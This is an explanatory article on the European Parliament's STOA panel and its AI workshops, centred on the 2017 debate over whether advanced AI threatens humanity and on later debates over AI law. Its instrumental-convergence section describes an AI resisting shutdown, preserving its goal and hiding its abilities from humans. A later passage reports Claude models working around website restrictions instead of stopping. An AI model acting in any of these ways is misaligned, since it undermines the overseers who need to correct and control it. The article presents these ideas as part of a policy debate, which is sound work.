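# The European Parliament's STOA panel: workshops and lectures on artificial intelligence

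## What STOA is and how its events on AI work

The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) consists of 27 of the Parliament's members (MEPs), who commission studies of new technologies and hold public events about them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been one of its main subjects since 2017. Scientists, philosophers, lawyers and officials have argued at its workshops and lectures over whether advanced AI threatens humanity, whether ethical principles are enough or AI needs binding law, and how AI affects public debate, democracy and science. STOA informs the parliamentary committees that work on legislation but cannot pass legislation itself.

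This kind of work is called technology assessment, meaning research for lawmakers on the likely effects of a technology and the options for dealing with it. The US Congress pioneered it in the 1970s with its Office of Technology Assessment, and many European parliaments later set up units of their own. The case for it is that few politicians can judge technical claims about subjects such as facial recognition, and some of the people who offer to explain those claims have a product to sell.

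### The panel and its staff

STOA has operated since 1987, according to Wikipedia's article *Science and Technology Options Assessment* (2023). The initials come from the panel's former name, which the article uses as its title. The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS, 2017), Parliament's in-house research department, still used that name in a September 2017 briefing. The panel has since changed its name but kept the initials.

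In January 2021 the panel had 27 members, according to STOA's *AI Repository* (2021): the Vice-President of the Parliament responsible for STOA and 26 MEPs appointed by eleven committees. The size has not changed; *Linking tech, science & policy* (Filote and Furman, 2024) lists four members in the leading group, called the Bureau, and 23 others. In 2023, according to Wikipedia, the committee on industry, research and energy held six seats, while the committees on civil liberties and legal affairs, which might be expected to have the most interest in AI and rights, held one each.

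The chair is Christian Ehler, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party. The panel re-elected him on 24 October 2024, with Lina Gálvez (Socialists and Democrats, Spain) and Ivars Ijabs (Renew, Latvia) as vice-chairs. Victor Negrescu, a Romanian Social Democrat, is the Vice-President responsible for STOA. According to the European Science-Media Hub's *European Parliament’s Science and Technology Panel (STOA) elects its leaders* (2024), the Bureau's term is two and a half years, so it should run until about April 2027.

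STOA's staff work in the Scientific Foresight Unit, which belongs to EPRS. STOA also oversees the European Science-Media Hub (ESMH), which brings scientists and journalists together and trains reporters. The panel meets in Strasbourg during plenary weeks and announces each meeting online with a webstream link and documents (Kuljanic and Millar, 2019). Meetings can be small. The minutes of a ninety-minute session on 18 January 2024 list ten panel members and nine people from the unit (STOA, 2024).

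### From an MEP's request to a public event

A committee or a single MEP proposes a project. The Bureau makes a recommendation, the full panel decides, and one or more panel members then oversee the work. At the January 2024 meeting, for instance, the Italian MEP Patrizia Toia proposed a study on the design of the EU's next research programme, and the panel discussed and approved it. At the same meeting, the panel endorsed guidelines for conducting and publishing studies.

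Outside authors usually do the research. Six authors from the University of the West of England, including Bird and Fox-Skelly, wrote the 2020 study *The ethics of artificial intelligence* at the panel's request, and the Scientific Foresight Unit managed the project. STOA's studies carry a standard disclaimer that the authors alone are responsible for the content and that their opinions do not represent an official position of the Parliament. The Parliament may well have voted against a study's conclusions.

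STOA often presents its studies in public. On 11 February 2022, a workshop presented its study of AI in healthcare, followed by a panel on digital health applications during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the programme (STOA, 2022). Many other workshops are not based on a study. STOA describes its workshops as discussion forums where MEPs can question experts on current subjects. The workshop on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request) on 7 November 2023 had a typical format. According to the programme (STOA, 2023), Ijabs opened it, a panel discussed the technology, and after a break a second panel discussed social and ethical effects. Both panels included an official of the European Commission and academics, and the second also included a researcher from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties.

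The annual lecture is grander and features eminent scientists, often Nobel laureates. STOA's publications range from full studies to briefings and short "At a glance" notes, many of which have titles beginning "What if". STOA produces a lot for a small unit. A Korean-language summary of its annual report for 2022 lists 14 studies, 12 shorter publications, 23 blog posts, 22 videos and podcasts, and nine events.

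### The Centre for Artificial Intelligence

On 19 December 2019 the panel decided to set up a Centre for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI) to intensify its work on AI. C4AI operated within STOA, on the panel's decisions, and was never a separate institute. Like STOA, it was tasked with carrying out studies, holding public events and providing a platform for exchanging information, but only on AI. It was also meant to help the EU influence global standards for AI. García Higuera (2020), in *STOA and the OECD Global Parliamentary Network join forces*, reports that Eva Kaili, the Greek Social Democrat who then chaired STOA, said the centre would promote "public trust, transparency and reflection" about the technology.

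Its main outside partner was the Global Parliamentary Network of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The network links members of parliament from 42 countries. STOA's panel agreed to the partnership on 11 September 2020, and the two sides announced it on 2 December at an online meeting of the network's AI group, attended by 120 parliamentarians and more than 100 parliamentary staff. They planned joint communication projects and a "Legislative Observatory on AI". The communication projects produced a first series of podcasts in 2021, and *STOA releases its second series of podcasts on artificial intelligence* (Lekaviciute, 2022) announced another in October 2022. In its annual report for 2021, STOA described its programme of activities with the network as complete.

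C4AI is probably no longer active, at least under that name. The latest dated reference to it is Lekaviciute's article, which describes the centre in the present tense. Filote and Furman leave it out of their review of STOA's achievements from 2019 to 2024, although the review gives AI a prominent place. STOA's current web page, *AI-related activities*, mentions neither the centre nor the OECD partnership. The page does repeat C4AI's old statement of purpose, about contributing to "the quality and coherence of discussion and policy-making", but names STOA instead of the centre. STOA seems to have dropped the name and taken back the work, apparently without announcing a closure.

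### The events, 2017 to 2026

STOA's *AI Repository* (2022) is a useful list of events left by C4AI. The February 2022 edition contains 18 events, seven more than the January 2021 edition. It covers a broad range, including a lecture on 6G networks and a workshop on election campaigns, but omits the OECD meeting of December 2020, which STOA co-organised.

The table adds that meeting and six later events. Two are the workshops of February 2022 and November 2023 described above. The third, on public perspectives, is undated and comes from the Korean summary. *Generative AI and scientific development* (García Higuera, 2025) reports on the fourth, a workshop of April 2025. The last two come from the European Science-Media Hub's (ESMH) *Civic AI* (2026) and *ESMH Summer School 2026* (2026). STOA ran or co-organised 21 of the 25 events, ESMH ran three and EPRS ran one.

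| Date | Event | Format | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Oct 2017 | Should we fear the future? | Workshop | Danger of advanced AI |
| 21 Nov 2017 | Media in the age of artificial intelligence | Annual lecture | Media |
| 7 Nov 2018 | How to win elections | Workshop | Campaign technology |
| 4 Dec 2018 | Quantum technologies, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity | Annual lecture | New computing and security |
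| 7 Feb 2019 | Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis and treatment | Workshop | Medicine |
| 20 Mar 2019 | Is artificial intelligence a human rights issue? | Workshop | Human rights |
| 3 Apr 2019 | Virality and influencers in digital communication | ESMH workshop | Online communication |
| 4–7 June 2019 | AI and journalism | ESMH summer school | Journalism |
| 29 Jan 2020 | The future of artificial intelligence for Europe | Workshop | European AI policy |
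| 16 Nov 2020 | Artificial intelligence and the rule of law | Athens Roundtable | Law |
| 2 Dec 2020 | Meeting of the OECD network's AI group | Online meeting | AI policy in parliaments |
| 9 Dec 2020 | Digital human rights and the future of democracy | Annual lecture | Rights in the pandemic |
| 23 Feb 2021 | Use of AI, big data and space technologies in terrestrial management | Workshop | Land management |
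| 23 Mar 2021 | Policy options for the ethical governance of disruptive technologies | Workshop | Ethics and governance |
| 30 Mar 2021 | Governing online platforms | Workshop | Platform regulation |
| 29 Sept 2021 | How will artificial intelligence change humanity? | EPRS roundtable | Social and political effects |
| 9 Nov 2021 | Sustainable finance | Workshop | AI and climate risk |
| 1 Dec 2021 | Edge computing, 6G and satellite communications | Annual lecture | Networks |
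| 6–7 Dec 2021 | Artificial intelligence and the rule of law | Athens Roundtable | Law |
| 11 Feb 2022 | Presentation of the study on AI in healthcare | Workshop | Medicine |
| 2022 | Artificial intelligence public perspectives | Event | Public attitudes |
| 7 Nov 2023 | Generative AI: opportunities, risks and challenges | Workshop | Generative AI |
| 29 Apr 2025 | Generative AI and scientific development | Workshop | AI in research |
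| 9 June 2026 | Workshop on civic AI | Workshop | Citizens and EU policymaking |
| 22–25 June 2026 | Science communication in the age of artificial intelligence | ESMH summer school | Journalism |

Only one of the 25 events, the first, was mainly about the danger of advanced AI. The EPRS roundtable of September 2021 has a similar-sounding title, but its subtitle refers to "the social and political implications of our digital futures". No title mentions AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) or AI safety. The 2023 workshop on generative AI comes closest to covering the general-purpose models that now dominate the field.

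Nineteen of the events fall before 2022 and only six after. Nobody seems to have kept a list like C4AI's after the repository stopped, so the table could easily be missing a workshop or two, which may explain some of the drop. Still, the annual lectures also suggest a decline. AI was in the title in 2017 and 2018. Since then the European Science-Media Hub has announced lectures on RNA technology (January 2023) and on making democracy work for everyone (January 2024), and it lists a more recent one on academic freedom in the United States. The notice *STOA publishes annual report for 2024* (2025) highlights textiles, alternative proteins, mental privacy, industrial pollutants and fishing technologies as the year's topics.

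The quieter years coincide with the passage of the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. The duties it sets depend on the risk of a use or model. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

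It is hard to establish how much STOA influenced the Act. Filote and Furman, writing on EPRS's own blog, credit the panel with "a crucial role" in shaping the EU's AI regulation, but they do not name a provision that resulted from a STOA study. The European Science-Media Hub's *STOA’s key work on artificial intelligence in the European Parliament’s legislative term* (2024) makes the more modest and believable claim that the panel's work contributed to the discussions that led up to the Act.

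### The calls of 2026 for more expertise

In June 2026, 45 MEPs wrote to the Parliament's President and the chairs of the political groups asking for a standing committee on AI and robotics. Their letter, Guzenina, Picierno and colleagues' *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026), makes a mainly geopolitical case. The signatories argue that Europe lags in investment, infrastructure and industrial scale while the United States and China compete for leadership in AI, possibly including artificial general intelligence and then superintelligence (a machine that clearly exceeds humans across the whole range of mental abilities). They also cite risks to jobs, the handling of health data and the spread of autonomous weapons. The committee they propose would monitor the technology, strengthen parliamentary oversight, form a strategy and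 see that the rules keep up with the technology.

STOA's job is to monitor the technology, but the letter does not mention STOA. Negrescu, the Vice-President responsible for it, still signed the letter, as did four other Vice-Presidents. Ehler, Gálvez and Ijabs did not. STOA can only advise the committees, which prepare the reports through which the Parliament takes its positions.

The obvious objection to a separate AI committee is that AI touches every policy area, so the committee would either duplicate the work of others or compete with them for legislative files. The signatories reply that it would coordinate the sectoral committees without replacing their work. None of the foreign precedents they cite is a standing parliamentary committee for AI, which weakens the comparison. Singapore's council belongs to the government, Australia's was a select committee, Canada's covers science and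 research in general, and the Council of Europe's is a steering committee on digital technologies. The European Parliament already had a special committee on AI in the last term, and it now has a working group on the AI Act, which has questioned the director of the Commission's AI Office on the Digital Omnibus.

The second call came from the full Parliament, which adopted a resolution on the institutional aspects of AI in European integration on 12 November 2026. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The Committee on Constitutional Affairs had scheduled a meeting with national parliaments on the same subject for 14 April, including a panel on a possible international convention on AI, according to the European Parliament's draft programme, *The institutional aspects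 of Artificial Intelligence in the context of European integration* (2026). In the resolution, MEPs accept AI as an aid to lawmaking, for example in evaluating existing legislation, but reject purely automated political decisions. They also call for an "AI observatory" in the Parliament, but the resolution does not create one. STOA and the OECD network announced a "Legislative Observatory on AI" in 2020, but STOA's current AI page does not mention it.

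## Does advanced AI threaten humanity? The debate of October 2017

The workshop "Should we fear the future?" took place in the Parliament on 19 October 2017, at the request of María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal MEP on the STOA panel. She wanted to know whether it is rational to be optimistic about AI. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for his books on human progress, gave the opening lecture. Four panellists followed him: Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London; Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford; Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden; and Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. STOA's own short account of the day is by Boucher and Lawrie (2017), in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*

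The panellists then wrote essays, which the European Parliamentary Research Service published on 26 March 2018 as *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018). The Spanish edition is Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018), *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* Pinker contributed only an endorsement, which praises the essayists as "real experts" and is reprinted in Boucher (2018), *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*.

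Giménez Barbat leaned towards the optimists in her foreword. She warned lawmakers against legislating on problems that do not exist, and gave the idea that a superintelligence will inevitably turn against humanity as an example of an exaggerated fear. None of the four essays contains that claim. Häggström argued only that a disaster is plausible enough that people should work out how to prevent it.

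Häggström's essay divides the question into whether AI development will ever reach superintelligence and, if it does, what a superintelligent machine would be inclined to do. The danger is real only if superintelligence is possible and might do something dangerous. Bentley denied that superintelligence will come, while Pinker denied that it would be dangerous unless someone built it to be. Häggström quotes both men from the Parliament's recording, but he chose the passages and was a party to the dispute.

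### Bentley's three laws

Narrow AI handles a limited range of tasks. *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* (Häggström, 2021) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with the flexibility and full range of human mental abilities. Bentley held that all real AI is narrow and will stay narrow. He told the workshop that superintelligence "is not going to emerge, that's the point!"

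Bentley, who builds AI systems, complained that people who do so rarely get a hearing in this debate. He compared the software inside modern products to gears and springs, saying that a broken gear can stop a machine but cannot turn into a killer robot. Häggström was unimpressed by the appeal to experience and remarked that nobody treats farmers as authorities on the future of agriculture. Bentley also offered arguments, which he summed up as three laws.

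Bentley argued that intelligence grows only under challenge. A police camera that reads number plates would not become cleverer even if it could rewrite its own code, because it would gain nothing from it. Most organisms survive without a brain. He concluded that no AI will escape its makers' control, because it will become only as intelligent as people force it to be.

The premise is reasonable, but people can automate the pressure that forces a program to improve. In 2018 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. Humans picked the games but didn't have to devise each new challenge.

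Bentley's law of structure is that more computing power does not help without the right design. The brain has different circuits for sight, movement and memory, and he thought that each new problem would likewise need a new algorithm. He wrote that no existing AI could use one method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game, steer a robot down a busy street, wash dishes and plan an investment strategy.

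This part of his essay has aged worst. Anthropic's Fable is a general model that also writes software. By July 2026, a counterexample found with it had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026), in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", noted that brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a counterexample. OpenAI (October 2026), in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

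Half of the tasks on Bentley's list are physical, such as washing dishes, and a proof about waves does not show that AI can do them. But Häggström has a good answer to arguments based on what AI still cannot do. Until someone builds AGI, humans will by definition do something better than AI, so the existence of such tasks is little evidence of how far off AGI is. In 2018 he dismissed as a straw man the idea that faster computers alone would produce superintelligence. But by 2021, after the language model GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2 through size alone, he thought it legitimate to ask whether brute-force scaling might supply the crucial ingredient.

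### Must an AI pass every possible test?

Bentley's remaining law is that intelligence needs exhaustive testing. Any change to a complex system can break something that used to work, so its makers have to test everything again. He argued that the amount of testing can grow exponentially.

His example is an AI that sorts objects into two classes, such as "road" and "obstacle". If each feature of an object can take ten values, one feature, such as colour, gives 10 kinds of object, two give 10 × 10 = 100, and *n* give 10^*n*. A hundred features give 10^100 kinds, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A computer checking a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36.

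The arithmetic is correct, but no engineer works to that standard. Bentley wrote that "partial testing is not sufficient", and Häggström replied that every engineering project relies on partial testing. Häggström suggested that Bentley calculate how many cases the developers of Microsoft Word would have had to try. Bentley's own example of good practice was Google's driverless cars, which had covered 2,777,585 km in autonomous mode by June 2016, but those drives also tested only a sample of possible situations. In his English text, Bentley demands tests on "all likely permutations" of a problem, whereas 10^100 is the number of possible permutations.

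Sampling works because the result does not depend on the total number of cases. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of the cases it meets, its chance of passing *n* randomly chosen tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*pn*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. Three million passes in a row are therefore good evidence of a failure rate below one in a million, whether there are a billion possible cases or 10^100.

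However, the tests have to resemble real use. One failure in a million may also be too many for a car, and testing would not work at all on a system that behaved well only when it was being tested. So Bentley had a point about trust, and his demand that safety-critical AI be certified is sensible, but it is odd to find the difficulty of testing reassuring. He quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who found it hard to see why anyone would install such systems widely without a lot of testing, though a company in a hurry might do so.

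Bentley also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which the mathematician David Wolpert published in 1996. According to the theorem, no learning algorithm beats any other on average across all possible problems. Bentley took this to mean that each new problem needs its own algorithm.

The theorem depends on averaging over every possible way of labelling the 10^100 objects as road or obstacle. Of the labellings that fit the AI's past experience, half make a new object road and half make it obstacle, so the AI can do no better than chance. But almost all of these labellings are noise, in which two nearly identical stretches of tarmac can get opposite labels. Real roads look like other roads, and a learner that uses this similarity will do better than one that does not. As Häggström points out, the theorem describes a world with no structure, and the creationist William Dembski had already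 misused it in the same way against evolution. The theorem also applies to human brains, yet people can learn both chess and cookery.

### When might it come?

Bentley's argument was stronger on the history of predictions. In 1961 Claude Shannon, a pioneer of computing, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within ten or fifteen years. Bentley feared that another round of hype would bring bad regulation and then a collapse in funding, as earlier rounds had. Häggström noted that Bentley wrote "we are terrible at predicting the future" but was the only one of the four essayists who claimed to know it. The failed predictions make the date of advanced AI uncertain, but it could still be soon.

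The essays cite two surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed the hundred most-cited AI researchers, whose median estimate for the arrival of human-level AGI was 2050. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence within the following thirty years. Grace and colleagues (2017) reported a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years, or by about 2062.

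In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) said 2047. These dates are similar to those given ten years earlier, but the questions are too different to conclude that a decade of rapid progress changed nothing. The 2026 question leaves out most physical work, which makes the milestone easier to reach, but requires better than "human-level" performance in everything else. Respondents also had to assume that the milestone would come this century, which ruled out answering later or never. They answered in April and May, before the Jacobian and local smoothing results.

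None of this gives a date for superintelligence. It does make Bentley's certainty very hard to defend.

### Pinker's case and the reply

Pinker's lecture presented long-run measures of human wellbeing as grounds for general optimism about the future. On AI, he argued more specifically that intelligence and the desire to dominate are separate, and that humans have both because they evolved by natural selection as competitive primates. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as saying that people who expect a clever machine to seize power "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

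Pinker was also replying to a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI runs a paperclip factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Its engineers keep improving it until, more or less by accident, it begins to improve itself and becomes superintelligent. It then turns the planet, including its people, into paperclips. At the workshop, Pinker's response was "don't build such stupid systems!" In a passage reposted as ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he argues that a machine which pursues one goal and ignores all others is "artificially stupid", and that no advanced society would put it in charge of anything.

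Häggström's reply draws on the work of Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Its first part is the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any final goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence. Intelligence here means the ability to steer the world towards a goal, whatever the goal is. Making paperclips seems stupid to humans because it conflicts with what they want. There are contrived exceptions to the thesis, such as the goal of staying less intelligent than a dog. The thesis supports Pinker's claim that intelligence does not bring a will to power, but it also implies that intelligence does not bring kindness or common sense.

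The other part is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals lead a capable agent to the same intermediate ones. Häggström lists five:

- staying switched on;
- acquiring hardware and other resources;
- improving its own software and hardware;
- keeping its final goal unchanged;
- hiding its goal or its abilities, if humans would object, until it can overcome their resistance.

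The reasoning is simplest for survival. A machine can't make paperclips or cure diseases while it is off, so nearly any goal gives it a reason to prevent a shutdown. Pinker told the workshop that a machine would do anything to survive if people gave it that goal. This exasperated Häggström, who had explained a few minutes earlier why a machine would try to survive even if nobody gave it that goal.

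Keeping the goal unchanged is the least obvious item. If the paperclip AI considered switching to conservation, it would still judge both options by its present goal, and so by how many paperclips each would produce. Keeping that goal would almost certainly produce more. Häggström therefore does not expect a superintelligence to abandon a bad goal on its own or to let people correct it.

On this view, people have to get an AI system's goals right beforehand. This is the aim of alignment, the work of making a system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Häggström separates the technical problem of putting goals into a machine from the ethical problem of which goals to choose and who should choose them. He thinks both are extremely hard, since even a small mistake about human values could be catastrophic in a superintelligence. He does not expect much from keeping the machine in a "box"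 with a narrow, guarded channel to the outside world, though that might work for a short time.

"Don't build such stupid systems" is a fair summary of what alignment researchers want, but it assumes that avoiding such systems is easy. Still, the theory describes an idealised agent that has a fixed goal and plans well over the long term, and real AI systems may not resemble it. Häggström admits that the theory does not have the status of a mathematical theorem, and he has written a paper on the challenges to it.

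Pinker has not changed his mind. A reader's comment on Hanania's website quotes him as writing that only a "hypothetical clueless engineer" would build an AI to maximise its power. The reader answers with Minsky's example of an AI that is told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and takes over as many computers as it can for the calculation. The example shows that a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster, but not how likely that is.

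There is now some evidence from real systems. In "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases a model had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. This is a mild form of what instrumental convergence predicts, because the restriction was an obstacle to the model's task. It counts against Pinker's view that such behaviour requires a foolish designer. But Anthropic judged the impact minimal, and working around a restriction is much milder than resisting shutdown. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is a form of containment.

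### Does the warning itself do harm?

Pinker had another objection, which would hold even if the risk were real. He said that the public already has nuclear war and climate change to worry about, and that one more threat to civilisation might overwhelm people so much that they give up on the future.

In his essay, Häggström treats this as a dilemma. If the risk is imaginary, people should stop discussing it for that reason alone, and Pinker's objection adds nothing. If it is real, Pinker is recommending that people ignore something that could kill them all. If nobody knows, open discussion is the way to find out, in keeping with the Enlightenment values Pinker champions. This argument is persuasive against silence but weaker against the more modest view that public attention is limited and experts should be careful how they use it.

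In the blog post *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI*, Häggström (2024) later conceded part of the point. He distinguishes pessimism about solving alignment from pessimism about whether humanity can agree not to build a dangerous AI. He thinks researchers would keep working on alignment even if the odds looked poor, because the problem is so interesting. But an agreement depends on trust, and a company or country that expects its rivals to race ahead has less reason to hold back, so despair about cooperation can bring about the race people fear. He has not become less worried, though. In the Lund lecture *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, Häggström (2025) called AI the greatest and most urgent question facing humanity.

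MEPs have heard the warning again since 2017. According to the campaign group PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a meeting in Brussels, "We are on a trajectory towards a loss of control." Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* listed Russell among the experts who doubt that AI threatens humanity's existence, and Häggström protested at the time that this was plainly wrong.

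### Brundage's conditional optimism

Brundage's essay *Scaling Up Humanity* describes how good the outcome could be if people first solve the problem of control, prevent a few from monopolising wealth and power, and avoid a race in which developers neglect safety. He did not predict that outcome. He thought that writers on AI had studied the risks closely but had paid little attention to the long-term benefits.

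He argues that AI is special because people can copy and speed up competence as they do any other software. This would accelerate almost every task, including scientific research. AI could also help with prisoner's dilemmas, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each party has an incentive to cheat. For example, it could monitor compliance with arms control treaties, and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, could keep people from seeing the raw information. Finally, automation could support a society in which nobody has to work and everyone lives at least as well as the most fortunate people ever have.

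Brundage acknowledged that the same surveillance could keep an authoritarian state in power indefinitely. His conditions also obscure a problem of timing. The race to build advanced AI is itself a prisoner's dilemma, which governments and companies would have to escape before they had the AI that is supposed to help them cooperate.

### Metzinger's charter

Metzinger wanted to drop the talk of optimism and pessimism and treat AI as a matter of risk management. He made fifteen recommendations to the EU, and a condensed English version appears in Wolff (2018), *Whither Artificial Intelligence?* He first called for a European charter on AI, followed by a global one. He argued that a global charter is necessary because strict rules in one place will push research to countries with lax ones, much as companies move profits to avoid tax. He thought success very unlikely under current incentives.

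He proposed two bans. One would have the EU prohibit research on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The EU would still fund research into how much autonomy is acceptable in purely defensive systems. Pinker had been relaxed about such weapons at the workshop, saying that only a madman would build a swarm of robots that hunts people by facial recognition, and that modern engineering is done by large teams, not lone madmen. Häggström replied that a very large team had built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Metzinger worried that as weapons react faster, it becomes rational for each side to take humans out of the decision, and that the arms race may then escape political control.

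His other ban would cover research that "risks or directly aims at" synthetic phenomenology, his term for artificial consciousness. A conscious machine might suffer, and people could copy it in huge numbers. It would have no legal status and nobody to represent its interests. Metzinger also wanted the EU to fund research on computational models of consciousness and suffering, which is hard to reconcile with the ban. Regulators would struggle to tell which projects risk creating consciousness without an accepted theory of it, but they might have to stop the research that could produce one.

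The remaining proposals include studies of a basic income, a code of conduct for researchers, and faster forms of governance. As a precedent for restraint, Metzinger cited the influenza researchers who voluntarily paused experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. He joined the European Commission's expert group on AI in 2018 and later criticised the ethics guidelines it produced.

### STOA's own view and the open questions

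Philip Boucher, the STOA analyst who managed the essay collection, gave his own view a year later in *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019). He writes that the term AI covers both tools for diagnosing cancer and self-replicating robots that might have extreme consequences centuries from now. He calls the tools a fact and the robots "a speculated and unlikely future". He does not rule out discussing either, but asks people to base their arguments on specific methods, contexts, timeframes and probabilities. His longer study, *Artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2020), also covers both current and speculative techniques.

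It is good advice, though "centuries" and "unlikely" are themselves a timeframe and a probability. The surveys cited in the collection Boucher had managed put human-level AI within decades. Dismissing self-replicating robots also doesn't answer Häggström's argument, which requires only a very capable system with the wrong goal. Boucher's point that present and speculative AI use different methods is less reassuring now that one general model can work on both software and research mathematics.

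Nobody yet knows how fast an AI that is good at designing AI would improve itself. Häggström left this open in 2018, because it depends on whether each gain in ability makes the next one easier or harder. People will have time to notice and correct mistakes if the gains become harder, but alignment may have to work the first time if they become easier. Nobody has shown that tests on weaker systems are a reliable guide to stronger ones, and such tests would be least reliable for a system with a reason to hide its goals.

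## Are ethical principles enough, or does AI need binding law?

Most of STOA's AI events dealt with software that organisations already use to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a visit from the police. There were broadly three positions on how to govern it: developers could follow voluntary ethical principles, lawmakers could pass binding rules to protect people's rights, or lawmakers could regulate lightly so that European companies do not fall further behind. Hardly anyone who spoke between 2019 and 2021 defended relying on voluntary principles alone, and most of the argument was about what a law should require.

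Nearly all the published accounts of these events come from STOA's staff, mainly the analyst Mihalis Kritikos, who also managed STOA's two 2019 studies of algorithms. The accounts often mention consensus and name few dissenters, so they may understate the disagreement.

### The case for enforceable rights

STOA and the Parliament's civil liberties committee held the workshop "Is artificial intelligence a human rights issue?" on 20 March 2019. The EU had no AI law then, but it had draft ethics guidelines from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and a parliamentary resolution that encouraged AI companies to set up ethics boards. Before the workshop, Kritikos (2019) asked in a paper with the same title whether such measures were sufficient.

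Much of the argument for law concerned facial recognition. *Does artificial intelligence threaten human rights?* (Kritikos, 2019) reports that Silkie Carlo of the British privacy group Big Brother Watch described flaws in UK police systems that could mislead officers, especially about women and minorities. She argued that no decision affecting human rights should be purely automated. Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted strict standards for government use. Can Yeginsu, a barrister, suggested an AI ombudsman to handle individuals' complaints.

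Lorena Jaume-Palasí, founder of the Ethical Tech Society, said that what matters is how people use the technology. Ekkehard Ernst, an economist at the International Labour Organization, worried that a few huge companies control the data and the development of AI, and proposed addressing this through intellectual property rights. His slides, *Humans vs machines* (Ernst, 2019), also covered the rising demand for skills and the polarisation of jobs.

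When the audience asked whether the EU's plans were enough, the panellists called for legally binding norms instead of "soft law", meaning guidelines and codes that no court enforces. They also suggested compulsory human rights impact assessments. *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights* (Saslow and Lorenz, 2019) similarly argues that the focus on ethical AI fails to address privacy and discrimination. Unlike ethical principles, human rights already have treaties and courts behind them. But an engineer cannot determine from a right to equal treatment which error rate is acceptable, and the panellists agreed that nobody had an established method for tracking AI's effects on rights.

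The same demand for law came up at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the rule of law, which STOA co-hosted online in November 2020 for more than 700 people. Eva Kaili, then STOA's chair, wanted a law similar to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), along with agreed metrics for ethical AI. Kritikos (2021) reports in *Digital revolution and legal evolution* that participants considered opaque algorithms with no clear chain of accountability unacceptable in legal decisions. Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, recommended that the EU work with UNESCO to make its ethical principles more specific. STOA also co-hosted the next edition, on 6 and 7 December 2021. The Council of Europe (2021) announced that the event would cover international AI policy and efforts to set standards and benchmarks.

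### How strict should the rules be?

The Commission wanted law too, but mainly for dangerous uses. Margrethe Vestager, its Executive Vice-President for digital policy, spoke at STOA's workshop on the future of AI for Europe on 29 January 2020, three weeks before the Commission published its white paper on AI. She favoured caution about high-risk applications, especially in healthcare and transport, along with norms that encourage innovation. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, called AI a "beast we need to tame" and asked for flexible, proportionate rules based on risk. He also wanted the EU to reconsider its open data policies so that those who create value profit from it. Kaili asked how Europe could gain digital sovereignty without protectionism (Kritikos, 2020, *Artificial intelligence made in Europe*).

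A risk-based law imposes stricter duties on developers when an error would be more likely or more harmful. A film recommender might face no special duties, while a program that allocates hospital treatment would face many. This spares most companies the stricter duties, but lawmakers must decide in advance which uses are dangerous.

The workshop on disruptive technologies took place on 23 March 2021, a month before the Commission proposed the AI Act. García Higuera, Kritikos and colleagues (2021) report in *Prioritising ethical principles in the governance of disruptive technologies* that one panel agreed certification schemes and self-regulation are not sufficient to deal with algorithmic bias and restore accountability. The draft programme in AI4Europe's *Policy options for the ethical governance of disruptive technologies* (2021) includes speakers from SAP and Google, but neither company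 had anyone on that panel.

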